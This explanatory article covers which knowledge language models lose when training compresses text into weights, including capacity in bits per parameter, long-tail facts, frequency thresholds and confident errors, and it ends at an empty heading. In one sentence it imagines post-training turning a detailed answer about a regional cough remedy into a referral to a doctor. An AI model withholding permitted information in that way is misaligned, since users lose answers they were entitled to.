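# Which knowledge is lost when language models compress their training text into weights

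## What does it mean to compress text into weights?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its weights (also called parameters) are the billions of numbers that together determine each prediction, and they hold everything it has learned. Developers set those numbers by training the model on a huge collection of web pages, books, papers and code. The collection takes up far more space than the weights, so training cannot store all of it. Some passages stay in the weights word for word, but much of the rest remains only in outline or leaves no usable trace. Knowledge that people seldom write about is the most likely to be lost, such as the history of a village or a custom that few of its practitioners have described online. It matters which knowledge the weights keep, because people now ask these models many of the questions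 they once looked up in encyclopedias, and developers hope the models can speak fairly for users of very different backgrounds.

### Learning by prediction

A model processes text as tokens, short chunks that are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, software compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody enters facts into the model directly, so if the weights end up holding the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it is because holding it made many pages slightly easier to predict.

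A freshly pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers then post-train it on example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks with checkable results, until it follows instructions and behaves as they intend. Post-training takes much less time than pretraining. Olmo 3 is a family of models whose makers, at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, publish the training data along with the weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days of pretraining and related stages for the 32-billion-parameter version, then about 9 days of post-training.

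According to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", those last days add very little knowledge, because models learn nearly everything in pretraining and post-training only brings it to the surface. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) made the idea measurable by looking for the shortest program that raises a given model to a given score. On some tasks 151 kilobytes was enough, about the size of one photograph. Critics of the hypothesis object that scores on many tasks keep rising with much more post-training. The experiment covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, so it bears only indirectly on obscure facts. But 151 kilobytes can't hold the histories of many villages, so it seems reasonable to attribute most of what a model knows about them to pretraining.

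### Prediction as compression

In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess a text one character at a time to estimate how much information written English carries. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) point out in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that developers essentially train language models to do well at this guessing game. Good prediction makes compression possible because two people who share the same predictor can send each other a text by transmitting only what the predictor misses.

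Information theory puts a price on each surprise. A token to which the model gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits: 1 bit at a probability of one half, 10 bits at one in 1,024, nothing at all if the model was certain and right. The average price over a text of N tokens is the cross-entropy loss, the quantity that pretraining pushes down:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

(Training software usually takes natural logarithms instead. Dividing its figure by 0.693 gives bits.)

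Arithmetic coding uses a model's token probabilities to compress a text into an actual file. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all the possible first tokens, giving each a slice as wide as its probability. It keeps the slice for the token that occurs, divides that slice in the same way for the second token, and continues to the end of the text. The final slice is as wide as the probability of the whole text, and a binary number chosen inside it is enough to identify the text. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) states that the code for the entire text is at most 2 bits longer than −log₂ of the text's probability, however long the text is.

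The average code length therefore has two main parts. One is the entropy of the text, which is the unpredictability that no model could remove. The other is a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities depart from the true ones. Training can reduce only the penalty, and every reduction shortens the code. That is why *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) describes ordinary language-model training as having "a maximum-compression objective".

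Restoring text from lossless compression requires both the coded file and the model that decodes it. Developers keep only the model, so the weights alone are a lossy compression of the training text. For example, if a web page names the mayor of a small town in 1923, and the trained model gives the right surname a probability of one in 1,024, the coded file would need 10 bits to specify the surname, and those 10 bits measure the information the weights lack.

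### Terabytes into gigabytes

We can estimate the sizes of the text and the weights for Olmo 3. Its 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in the main pretraining stage, and its 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion. Ettinger and colleagues report that their cleaned pool of web pages contains 36.5 trillion bytes, or 8.14 trillion tokens, which is about 4.48 bytes per token. Each weight takes up 2 bytes in the number format they used for training.

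| | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 5.93 trillion | 5.5 trillion |
| Size of that text | 26.6 terabytes | 24.7 terabytes |
| Size of the weights | 14 gigabytes | 64 gigabytes |
| Text to weights | about 1,900 to 1 | about 385 to 1 |

These figures are rough because web pages made up only 76% of the mix, and code or scientific papers may have a different number of bytes per token. For ordinary web text, Scheibner and colleagues counted 4.79 characters per token with the same tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens), which would raise the ratios slightly. The Olmo team also deliberately repeated some material, up to a limit of roughly four to seven times. If every document had appeared seven times, the distinct text would still be 55 times the size of the larger model's weights.

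English text is highly redundant, so its raw size overstates how much there is to store. But even if a code stored the text at half a bit per character, a sixteenth of its raw size, the larger model's training text would take up about 1.5 terabytes, 24 times the size of its weights. The weights therefore cannot hold most of the text's detail, especially since experiments suggest that only a few of the 16 bits in each weight can be used as memory.

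The amount of text compressed into each weight varies widely between models. *Prelude 9B*, the first official model from the European consortium OpenEuroLLM, has 9.1 billion weights and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, or about 1,100 tokens per weight. The larger Olmo 3 model was trained on about 170 per weight. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro on more than 32 trillion tokens, but lists the model at 1.6 trillion weights, which works out to only about 20 tokens per weight. At least on paper, the biggest models have much less need to discard information.

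### The long tail

How often a detail appears in the training text strongly affects whether the model loses it. The linguist George Zipf observed that in a large body of text the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. Facts on the web follow roughly the same pattern, according to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026). The table below applies Zipf's law to an imaginary collection of one million facts, the most common of which appears a million times.

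| Rank of the fact | Times it appears | Share of all mentions that go to this fact and commoner ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 7% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 20% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 100% |

A thousand facts account for more than half of all mentions, while 900,000 facts appear fewer than ten times each and together account for 16%. This is the long tail, the many facts, languages and practices that are each rare but together make up most of what there is to know. Real collections follow the law only approximately, so the exact percentages would differ, but a small share of facts would still get most of the mentions.

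If learning a fact reduces the training loss by 10 bits each time the fact comes up, then learning the 100th most common fact saves 100,000 bits over the whole of training, while learning the 100,000th saves only 100. The model could save another 100 bits just by getting slightly better at predicting cookie notices. Badhe and colleagues describe the same imbalance in the weights, where the average update from a fact is proportional to its frequency, and updates from more common material often overwrite those from a rare fact.

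### What forgetting is good for

The need to save space makes a model drop details, but it also leads the model to generalize. Storing the rule "add an s" with a list of exceptions takes far less space than storing the plural of every English noun separately, and the rule also covers nouns that never appeared in the plural in the training text. No rule yields the date of a village fair, so a model must either store an arbitrary fact like that separately or lose it.

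In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) compare training to MP3 and JPEG compression, which saves space by leaving out sounds and shades of color that people hardly notice. They examined a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model at successive points in pretraining and estimated how much information its internal activity held about the input text and about the text that followed. The model gained information at first, then slowly lost what did not help with prediction. Across six model families, models that held more information about the text that followed, relative to what they retained about the input, tended to score higher on benchmarks. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters compressed little in the later part of training.

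This is decent evidence that compression and ability go together, but it doesn't show that one causes the other. The measurements also concern what a model keeps of a passage as it reads, not which facts its weights hold. Conklin and colleagues themselves cite earlier work on simpler networks in which generalization did not strictly require compression.

Engineers chose what MP3 leaves out by studying human hearing, but nobody made such a choice for language models. Training drops whatever does little to lower the average loss, even if many people would want it.

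### Four meanings of "lost"

When a model fails to produce a piece of knowledge, any of four things may have happened.

A model may lack some knowledge because its training data never contained it. If a grandmother teaches her family a recipe at the stove and nobody writes it down, no model can learn it from text. Filtering can also exclude knowledge that was written down. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents, and their filters, including one that kept only documents with English text, left 38.8 billion before they removed duplicates.

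Knowledge can also be in the training data without the model learning it. For example, two web pages in the training text might give the year a village football club played its first match, yet the model assigns that year no more probability than the years around it, even when prompted with the beginning of the sentence that states it.

Sometimes the weights encode a fact, meaning that the model can reproduce it in a context like the one it trained on, but the model cannot recall it in another form. For example, a model may correctly finish the sentence "The founder of the bakery on Mill Lane was", as it appeared on a web page, but fail when a user asks which bakery that person founded. Similarly, a singer may be unable to recall the first line of a song's third verse until they are singing the second.

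Finally, a later step may have removed or distorted what the model could once produce. For example, a model might describe a regional cough remedy in detail before post-training but tell the user to see a doctor afterwards.

To tell these kinds of loss apart, a researcher has to search the training text for the fact, try the model on the original sentence, ask again in other words, and run the same questions on versions from before and after post-training. Olmo 3 provides the access needed for all of this. OpenEuroLLM has also published Prelude's training data and intermediate versions, though the instruction-following version was not yet available at release. When a commercial model with secret training text gives a wrong answer about a village, an outsider usually cannot tell which kind of loss caused it.

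Badhe and colleagues instead sort rare knowledge by subject (linguistic, cultural, specialist or temporal) and the causes of loss by where in the system they arise. Two of these causes, pretraining's bias toward common patterns and the limits on how a model can represent rare words and names, mostly keep the model from learning the knowledge. A third, post-training, corresponds to removal or distortion by a later step. The last category covers failures at the moment of answering. The model may fail to recall a fact because the prompt is too unlike the training text. The system may also discard improbable tokens as it writes, and so delete a correct but rare answer that the weights had supplied. This second failure belongs with the later steps.

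Their list of causes omits text that was never in the training data. They cover such gaps only among the subjects, mainly as events that happened after the training text was collected. For a language or culture with little writing online, missing text is the first thing to check for.

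## How much factual knowledge can the weights hold?

Nobody knows how many bits of knowledge a real web page contains, so researchers measure a model's capacity by training it on made-up facts, each drawn at random from a list of known length. They use the list's length to calculate exactly how much information each fact carries, and after training they can check how much of it the weights have kept.

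### The price of a fact

Suppose 1,000 invented people each come from one of 8 towns, picked at random. Three yes-or-no questions can identify a town, so each hometown carries 3 bits and the whole list carries 3,000. In general, M facts, each with K equally likely answers, carry M × log₂ K bits.

However it is trained, a model needs at least M × log₂ K bits of weights to store M facts that each have K equally likely answers. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives a short proof. A model with W weights of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) possible settings. There are K^M possible combinations of answers, and each needs its own setting, because two copies of a model with identical weights give identical answers. So 2^(bW) must be at least K^M, and taking logarithms gives bW ≥ M × log₂ K. At 16 bits per weight, the 1,000 hometowns need at least 188 weights. Training may well need many more, and we can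 only find out how many by experiment.

### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, ran the best-known of these experiments. They generated biographies of up to 10 million invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. A birth date carried 16 bits because it was one of 67,200 possibilities, and an employer carried 8 because it was one of 263. The six attributes together carried 47.6 bits per person, and the name added between 4 and 14 more, depending on how many people there were.

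They then trained models of between 1 million and 500 million weights only on these biographies, rewording the sentences so that each model saw every fact 1,000 times in varied form. To score a model, they added up the bits of information it still lacked about the words that carried facts, then subtracted that sum from the total number of bits in the facts. For example, a model that gave the right employer a probability of one half still lacked 1 of the 8 bits and got credit for the other 7.

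The best models stored between 2 and 2.3 bits of knowledge per parameter, whether they were deep and narrow or shallow and wide. Rounding the weights to 8 bits after training made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced storage to about 0.7 bits per parameter. At 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, although their comparison relies on a guess about how much knowledge 20.5 billion words contain.

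An encyclopedia fits easily in the weights, but models still lose facts it would include because many of them appear far fewer than 1,000 times in the training text. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter, and few facts about a village appear on the web even 100 times.

Other text in the training mix reduced capacity much further. Allen-Zhu and Li used a mix in which seven eighths of the tokens were "junk", biographies of 100 million other people who each came up too rarely for the model to learn much about them. With 100 exposures per useful fact, capacity for the useful biographies fell by a factor of 20. Even with 1,000 exposures, it was 1.3 times lower than with 100 exposures and no junk. When the junk instead repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people, it did not reduce capacity, so the loss came from the variety of the other text rather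 than its volume.

The loss of capacity at 100 exposures fell from 20-fold to 2-fold when every useful biography began with a special token, much as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia. This helps facts on a site full of other learnable facts, but it would do little for a village history on somebody's personal page. The word "junk" is slightly unfair, since the junk biographies differed from the useful ones only in having more obscure subjects. Much of the long tail would count as junk by this definition.

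### Why another experiment found 3.6

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048, so that each token held 11 bits and each sequence 704. They counted the bits a trained model saved in compressing the sequences as memorized, and enlarged the data set until that total stopped rising. Storing the weights in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits did not add capacity.

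The two figures measure different things. Morris and colleagues tested recitation, counting everything that made a sequence easier to predict from its own beginning. In the biography experiments, the model had to supply facts such as a particular person's employer from sentences that could be worded in many ways. It also had to store enough English to read those sentences, which the figure doesn't count. Training length also differed. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences, so each sequence in a set of 100,000 appeared about 20,000 times. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is probably best treated as a ceiling on raw storage, and 2 as what a model can keep as usable facts under very good conditions.

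Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text. To measure only what the models stored about particular passages, they subtracted whatever a reference model trained on much more text could already predict. Models memorized the individual passages in small collections. As collections grew beyond a model's capacity, the model stored less about each passage and got better at predicting new text. After training on the largest collections, which were deduplicated, models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones.

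Other set-ups give lower numbers. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter for random 100-bit strings whose frequencies followed Zipf's law. Their models stored the strings roughly in order of frequency. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for random labels, using Morris and colleagues' method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed commercial models from the obscure facts they can produce, uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

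All of these experiments found that capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights, or nearly so. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, blaming short training and poor tuning in earlier work. They gave models up to 40,000 exposures to each of as many as 49,920 random facts, and found that the width of the smallest network that learned them all grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But their main count of weights leaves out the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for every name and which grew along with the facts in their experiments. The counting proof shows that the information must be stored somewhere, and the table is the obvious candidate. The result therefore doesn't show that a whole model can hold more than the proportional rule allows.

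For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a capacity of 2 bits per parameter comes to 8 gigabytes, and 3.6 bits comes to about 14 gigabytes. Even the larger figure is under 1% of the roughly 1.5 terabytes its training text would fill after compression.

### Seen but stored too roughly

A model that has run out of room can fail on a fact that was in its training text. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, derived the lowest error rate that any system could reach in this position. Their bound uses four quantities:

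- N is the number of possible questions.
- K is the number of possible answers to each question, with the right one chosen at random.
- M is the number of questions whose answers the learner saw in training.
- B is the number of bits its memory can hold.

The test picks one of the N questions at random, and the learner has to answer without looking anything up.

A fraction 1 − M/N of the questions never appeared in training. The learner can only guess at these, and with K possible answers it guesses wrong with probability 1 − 1/K, which is 90% when K = 10.

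The M answers it did see have to share the memory, which leaves B/M bits for each. If that is at least log₂ K, the memory can hold them all exactly. If it is less, some answers must come out wrong, and a counting argument shows how many. The answers could form K^M different lists, but B bits can distinguish only 2^B, so each list in memory has to stand in for many true ones. If we let a share D of the answers be wrong, one stored list can stand in for all the lists that differ from it in about D × M places. There are roughly 2^(M × [h(D) + D log₂(K − 1)]) of those. The term h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D) accounts for which answers are wrong, and D log₂(K − 1) for what the true answers are in those places. For the stored lists to cover all K^M possibilities between them, we need

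B/M ≥ log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1)

Wang and colleagues write δ*(B/M) for the smallest D that satisfies this. Weighting seen and unseen questions by how often the test picks them gives the coverage-compression bound:

error ≥ (M/N) × δ*(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

The first term comes from facts that the learner saw but stored too roughly, and the second from facts it never saw.

In their example there are ten possible answers, so storing each one takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, and a memory of 160 bits can hold about 48 facts without error. The table shows what happens as a learner with that memory sees more of the 5,000 facts and must treat them all alike.

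| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Lowest error on seen facts | Lowest error on all 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 83.1% | 83.1% |

In this example, extra data raises the learner's error on the facts it has seen towards 90%, the rate for pure guessing, so anyone who asks about one of the first 50 facts gets a less reliable answer. The overall error still falls, because remembering every fact very vaguely produces fewer errors than guessing at most of them. A learner could also store 48 facts exactly and ignore the rest, but its overall error would then stay at 89.1% however many facts it saw.

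Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real models. They taught Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, a set of made-up names that each went with a random digit. The model's own weights stayed frozen, and only an adapter learned, which is a small set of added weights whose size depends on a setting called rank. These are the error rates when they asked for the digits directly:

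| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Error rates rose with the number of facts, though larger adapters could hold more facts before accuracy collapsed. The error rate for names absent from training stayed near 90%, as it should. Errors also depended on how the question was worded. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 8,192 facts answered 33% of direct questions incorrectly and 57% of paraphrased ones.

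These results move in the direction the bound predicts, but the adapters were probably not full. The 28,672 digits amount to about 95,000 bits in total, while even the rank-4 adapter has about 3 million weights, going by the published dimensions of Qwen3-8B. Each fact was seen only 20 times (two sentences over ten passes), far below the 100 exposures at which capacity had already halved in the biography experiments, so too little training could explain much of the error. Wang and colleagues also warn that rank is only a stand-in for B and that real knowledge has patterns their random digits lack. The bound also gives the learner an index of the questions it has seen, without counting the bits a real memory would need to store it.

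### Why limited memory can produce confident errors

The coverage-compression bound says how often a learner must be wrong, but not how sure it will be. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, address this with a theorem about membership testing, the task of judging whether a claim belongs to a list of known facts. It rests on strong assumptions:

- The facts are a random selection from a larger set of plausible claims, so no pattern gives them away.
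- They make up a vanishingly small share of that set.
- The world is closed, meaning that every claim off the list counts as false, and the training data contain no mistakes.
- The model gives each claim a confidence x between 0 and 1. Its penalty is −ln x if the claim is a fact and −ln(1 − x) if it isn't.

Guo and Li prove that the memory needed per fact depends on how much the distribution of the model's confidence on facts differs from the distribution on false claims, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With the penalty they use, only one pattern makes the best use of limited memory. All facts get the same high confidence, a share q of false claims get that same confidence, and the rest get zero. If the memory has r bits per fact, then q = 2^(−r).

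If 1,024 surnames are plausible for the mayor of a small town in 1923, then with 10 bits per fact, about one wrong surname would score as highly as the right one. With 5 bits, about 32 would.

The model is like a doorman who remembers only the guests' initials. He admits every guest, but also any stranger whose initials match, and he has no grounds for being less sure about the stranger. For the same reason, no confidence threshold can remove the model's errors of this kind and keep the facts.

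The all-or-nothing pattern depends on the penalty. If a system only accepts or rejects claims and is scored on the rate of each kind of mistake, it can accept fewer false claims by rejecting some true ones. But it can't avoid accepting some false claims unless it has unlimited memory or rejects everything.

Small models that learned 15,145 random strings of letters gave some false strings the same high confidence as true ones, and their memory use came within about 12% of the theoretical minimum. But when training put less weight on the facts, the models' confidence spread out more than the theorem predicts.

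The theorem shows that perfect data alone would not prevent confident errors about arbitrary facts. It is less clear whether the theorem explains the errors of today's chatbots, since pretraining doesn't label false claims as false, and a claim missing from the training text may well be true.

### Rules are cheap, exceptions are not

Nearly all of the facts in these experiments were arbitrary, so the models had to store each one in full. Facts that follow from a rule, like regular plurals, take up much less capacity.

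One such rule in the biographies was that people always worked in the city where their employer had its headquarters. If the cities had been random, storing them for 10 million people would have taken about 80 million bits. With the rule, a model needs to store only a list of 263 headquarters, which takes about 2,100 bits, so Allen-Zhu and Li rightly counted the place of work as no extra knowledge.

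Models do take advantage of rules like this. Basareh and colleagues found that networks could store more facts when some followed from others, for instance when a relation held in both directions. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the error was 45% on 8,192 independent answers but 9% on 8,192 answers that followed from 820 base facts. The saving was still smaller than their theory allows. The error was 56% on 28,672 questions whose answers followed from 2,868 base facts, although it was only 8% on 2,048 independent facts. Evidently the models also had to learn how to apply the rule.

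Exceptions take up more capacity than they may seem to, because a model has to store which cases are exceptional as well as what happens in them. In a region of 10,000 villages, for example, 9,900 might hold their market on Saturday and 100 on some other day. Identifying the 100 exceptions takes about 800 bits, and recording their market days takes another 260, so each exception takes about 11 bits. A model that stored only the rule would use almost no capacity and give the correct day for 99% of the villages.

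Most local names and dates take many bits to store, and general knowledge can reduce the number only a little. If a village could have been founded in any of the past 1,000 years, storing the year takes 10 bits. Knowing that settlers reached the region in the 19th century reduces that to 6.6 bits, which the model still has to store for that particular village.

According to Guo and Li, these arbitrary facts also have to share the model's capacity with grammar, reasoning and other regularities, and training tends to learn the regularities first because they reduce the loss the most. The 8 gigabytes estimated for Olmo 3 therefore have to hold much more than facts, and nobody has measured how much is left for the facts.

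## How often must a fact appear before a model learns it?

Models tend to learn facts that appear often in their training text and miss the rest. Researchers have spent several years trying to find how often a fact must appear before a model learns it.

### Counting documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, made the first large measurement. For a trivia question such as which city the poet Dante was born in, they counted the documents in the training text that mentioned both Dante and Florence. To distinguish people who share a name, they used entity-linking software, which matches each name in a text to a database entry. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks.

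The largest model in the BLOOM family, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions that had about 10 relevant training documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. These counts include many documents that don't give the answer. When the researchers read 300 of the matching documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, so a count of 10 probably means three or four documents that state the answer.

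Questions about obscure subjects don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who had the relevant passage in front of them did best on those questions. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on questions with few, because the first model could seldom answer those either.

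Training on more text of the same sort would probably help little, because a fact that is rare in one collection is usually rare in others. The researchers ranked facts by how many documents supported them in five collections, and the rankings were very similar (correlations of 0.87 to 0.97). Accuracy on rare facts rose only slowly with model size. If the trend for questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents continued, a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people. The paper's introduction gives a quadrillion as an example, a thousand times fewer. Adding three Wikipedia passages to the prompt worked much better, especially for rare facts.

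For *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen, Asai and colleagues built PopQA, a test of 14,000 questions drawn from the public database Wikidata. They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page instead of counting documents. This takes little effort and works even when a model's training text is secret, although page views measure what people read rather than what they write. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, one with 20 billion got 16%, and OpenAI's GPT-3 got 19%. Some of those answers were guesses, such as a nationality inferred from a surname. Mallen and colleagues concluded that making models larger mainly improves their recall of popular facts.

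Scores on rare facts can understate what a model knows. Kumar, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge*, found that GPT-3 correctly answered 22.1% of questions about subjects with fewer than three entries in Wikidata. They then read 100 of the answers marked wrong and found that only 45 were plainly wrong. In other cases the answer was broader or narrower than the expected one, the answer was right but worded differently, or the software had written a bad question.

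Later work confirmed that frequency matters but revised the earlier view of what larger models gain. Researchers inserted made-up facts into web text at chosen frequencies and found that a small change in model size or in the mix of text could take a model from knowing almost none of them to knowing most. They also found that larger models could answer PopQA questions about less popular facts that smaller models missed.

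### Why one mention can be worth storing

Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a model can lose a lot of accuracy by ignoring anything it sees only once.

His theory concerns classification, such as naming the species of birds in photographs. Each class contains many subgroups, such as birds of one species seen from below or half hidden by leaves, and most subgroups are rare. In a collection of n examples, many subgroups appear exactly once. Some of these are so rare that the learner will probably never see them again, so memorizing their examples is a waste. Others have a frequency of around 1/n, so they will probably appear about once in the next n examples too. The learner can't tell from a single example whether its subgroup is likely to reappear, so it must memorize both kinds to get close to the best possible accuracy.

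By Feldman's definition, the amount of memorization of example i is

mem(i) = P(right on i after training with i) − P(right on i after training without i)

In his numerical example, 50,000 subgroups follow Zipf's law and the learner sees n = 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroups. Each of these that the learner fails to fit adds 0.47/n to its expected error. With ten equally common labels, a guess is right a tenth of the time, so ignoring all these examples raises the expected error by about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points. The lowest possible error is about 15%.

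When a model doesn't memorize rare examples, it loses accuracy mostly on the rare subgroups they come from. Feldman uses this to explain why methods that limit memorization, such as privacy protections and model compression, reduce accuracy more on small groups. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument and suggests that memorized rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

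But Feldman's learner has unlimited memory. In a language model, storing a fact about a village displaces other information, and that loss may outweigh the benefit of having the fact even if the village comes up again.

### Sudden jumps in learning

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, measured this competition directly. Like Allen-Zhu and Li, they trained models on biographies of invented people, here with five random attributes each, but they mixed in ordinary web pages. The mixing ratio r is the share of training tokens that comes from the biographies. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it continued with exactly the right words.

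The table shows results for a model with 70 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens, including biographies of 320,000 people. Guessing would score 0.4%.

| Mixing ratio | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Model size had a similar effect. With the mixing ratio fixed, models below a certain size scored near zero, while somewhat larger ones scored above 60%. The jump also occurred at a higher ratio when there were more facts to learn. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on facts about 1.28 million people, scored near zero at ratios up to 30% but reached 80% at a ratio of 40%.

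To test whether the models just needed more training, Gu and colleagues continued training the 70-million-parameter model at a ratio of 20% until it had processed 512 billion tokens, including each biography about 3,000 times. It still recalled almost nothing. The larger model also recalled almost nothing after about 200 exposures to each biography.

The small model had enough capacity to store these facts. Each person's five attributes contain about 46 bits, or 15 million bits for all 320,000 people. At the 2 bits per parameter found in the earlier biography experiments, its 70 million parameters could hold 140 million bits, more than nine times as much. The model evidently used its capacity for web text instead.

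When biographies made up a large share of the training data, the training time needed to reach a given accuracy was inversely proportional to that share, so halving the share doubled the time. Below a share of about 40%, the time rose much faster. At 25%, it was more than twice the time predicted by even an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares.

Gu and colleagues got the same result for the small model from three random starting points, but most of the other runs were too expensive to repeat. They saw similar jumps in models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, though these tests used data on at most 20,000 people and much shorter training. Skills can show the same pattern, as they found when models learned to calculate the slope of a line. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports a similar split among Olmo 2 models, whose training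 text contained nothing planted for the test. The 13- and 32-billion-parameter versions learned to compare entities properly, while the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions never did.

### The knapsack argument

Gu and colleagues explain the jumps by comparing how a model stores information to packing a knapsack with a weight limit. The best plan is to take the items with the most value per kilogram. A model's capacity is limited in bits, and the value of storing something is how much it lowers the average loss.

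Suppose a fact carries H bits and appears f times per token of training text. Every time it comes up, a model that doesn't know it pays H bits of extra loss. Storing the fact takes H bits of capacity and lowers the average loss by f × H, so each bit of capacity saves f. The size of the fact cancels out, and in theory a birth date should need no higher a frequency than a birth city. (In practice dates lagged behind. At a mixing ratio of 40% the small model recalled 17% of them, against 41% to 51% for the other attributes.)

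The competing use of that capacity is to predict web text better. Earlier research found that loss on web text falls with model size roughly as a power law:

L(M) = C + A × M^(−α)

M is the model's capacity, C is the loss that no amount of capacity could remove, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. The derivative gives the saving from one more bit of capacity:

−dL/dM = αA × M^(−(α+1))

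The saving shrinks as M grows, because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns. If web text makes up nearly all of the training mix, the model should store the fact only when f is larger than this saving. The threshold frequency is therefore

f_threshold ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

(When the facts take up a larger share of the mix, the saving on web text has to be multiplied by 1 − r.)

The jumps are so sudden because all the biographies in the mix had the same frequency and therefore became worth learning at the same point. Real facts have many different frequencies and cross the threshold one after another, so a model's overall knowledge can grow smoothly even if each fact has its own threshold.

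The derivation describes an ideal learner that has trained for long enough and uses every bit optimally, which real training only approximates. Even so, the result after 3,000 exposures matches the derivation's counterintuitive prediction that a model ignores facts it has room for.

### What a larger model gains

To test the threshold law, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups, assigned each group a different frequency, and mixed them into web text at a ratio of 1%. For each model size, they found the frequency below which accuracy dropped under 80%. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The loss on web text gave α = 0.283, so the law predicted an exponent of 1.283, which is reasonably close to the measured value.

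A model ten times larger therefore has a threshold lower by a factor of about 14 (10^1.152) using the measured exponent, or about 19 (10^1.283) using the predicted one.

In the imaginary collection of a million facts that follow Zipf's law, a model that needs 1,000 mentions to learn a fact would learn the 1,000 most common ones. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger would need only about 70 mentions and would learn about 14,000 facts, still missing 98.6% of the collection. Learning the facts mentioned only once from the same training text would require a model about 400 times larger than the first.

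Gu and colleagues also tested the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 model families on PopQA. They looked for the lowest popularity above which a model still got 60% of questions right, and this threshold also fell roughly as a power of model size. This can be consistent with the flat scores that Mallen and colleagues found for the least popular questions, because accuracy on those questions would stay low until the threshold fell to their level of popularity.

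For real models, though, the law is only approximate. The slope differed between model families, which were also trained on different text. Gu and colleagues fitted one line to 30 models and used it to estimate GPT-4's size at 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

### A share of the text, not a fixed count

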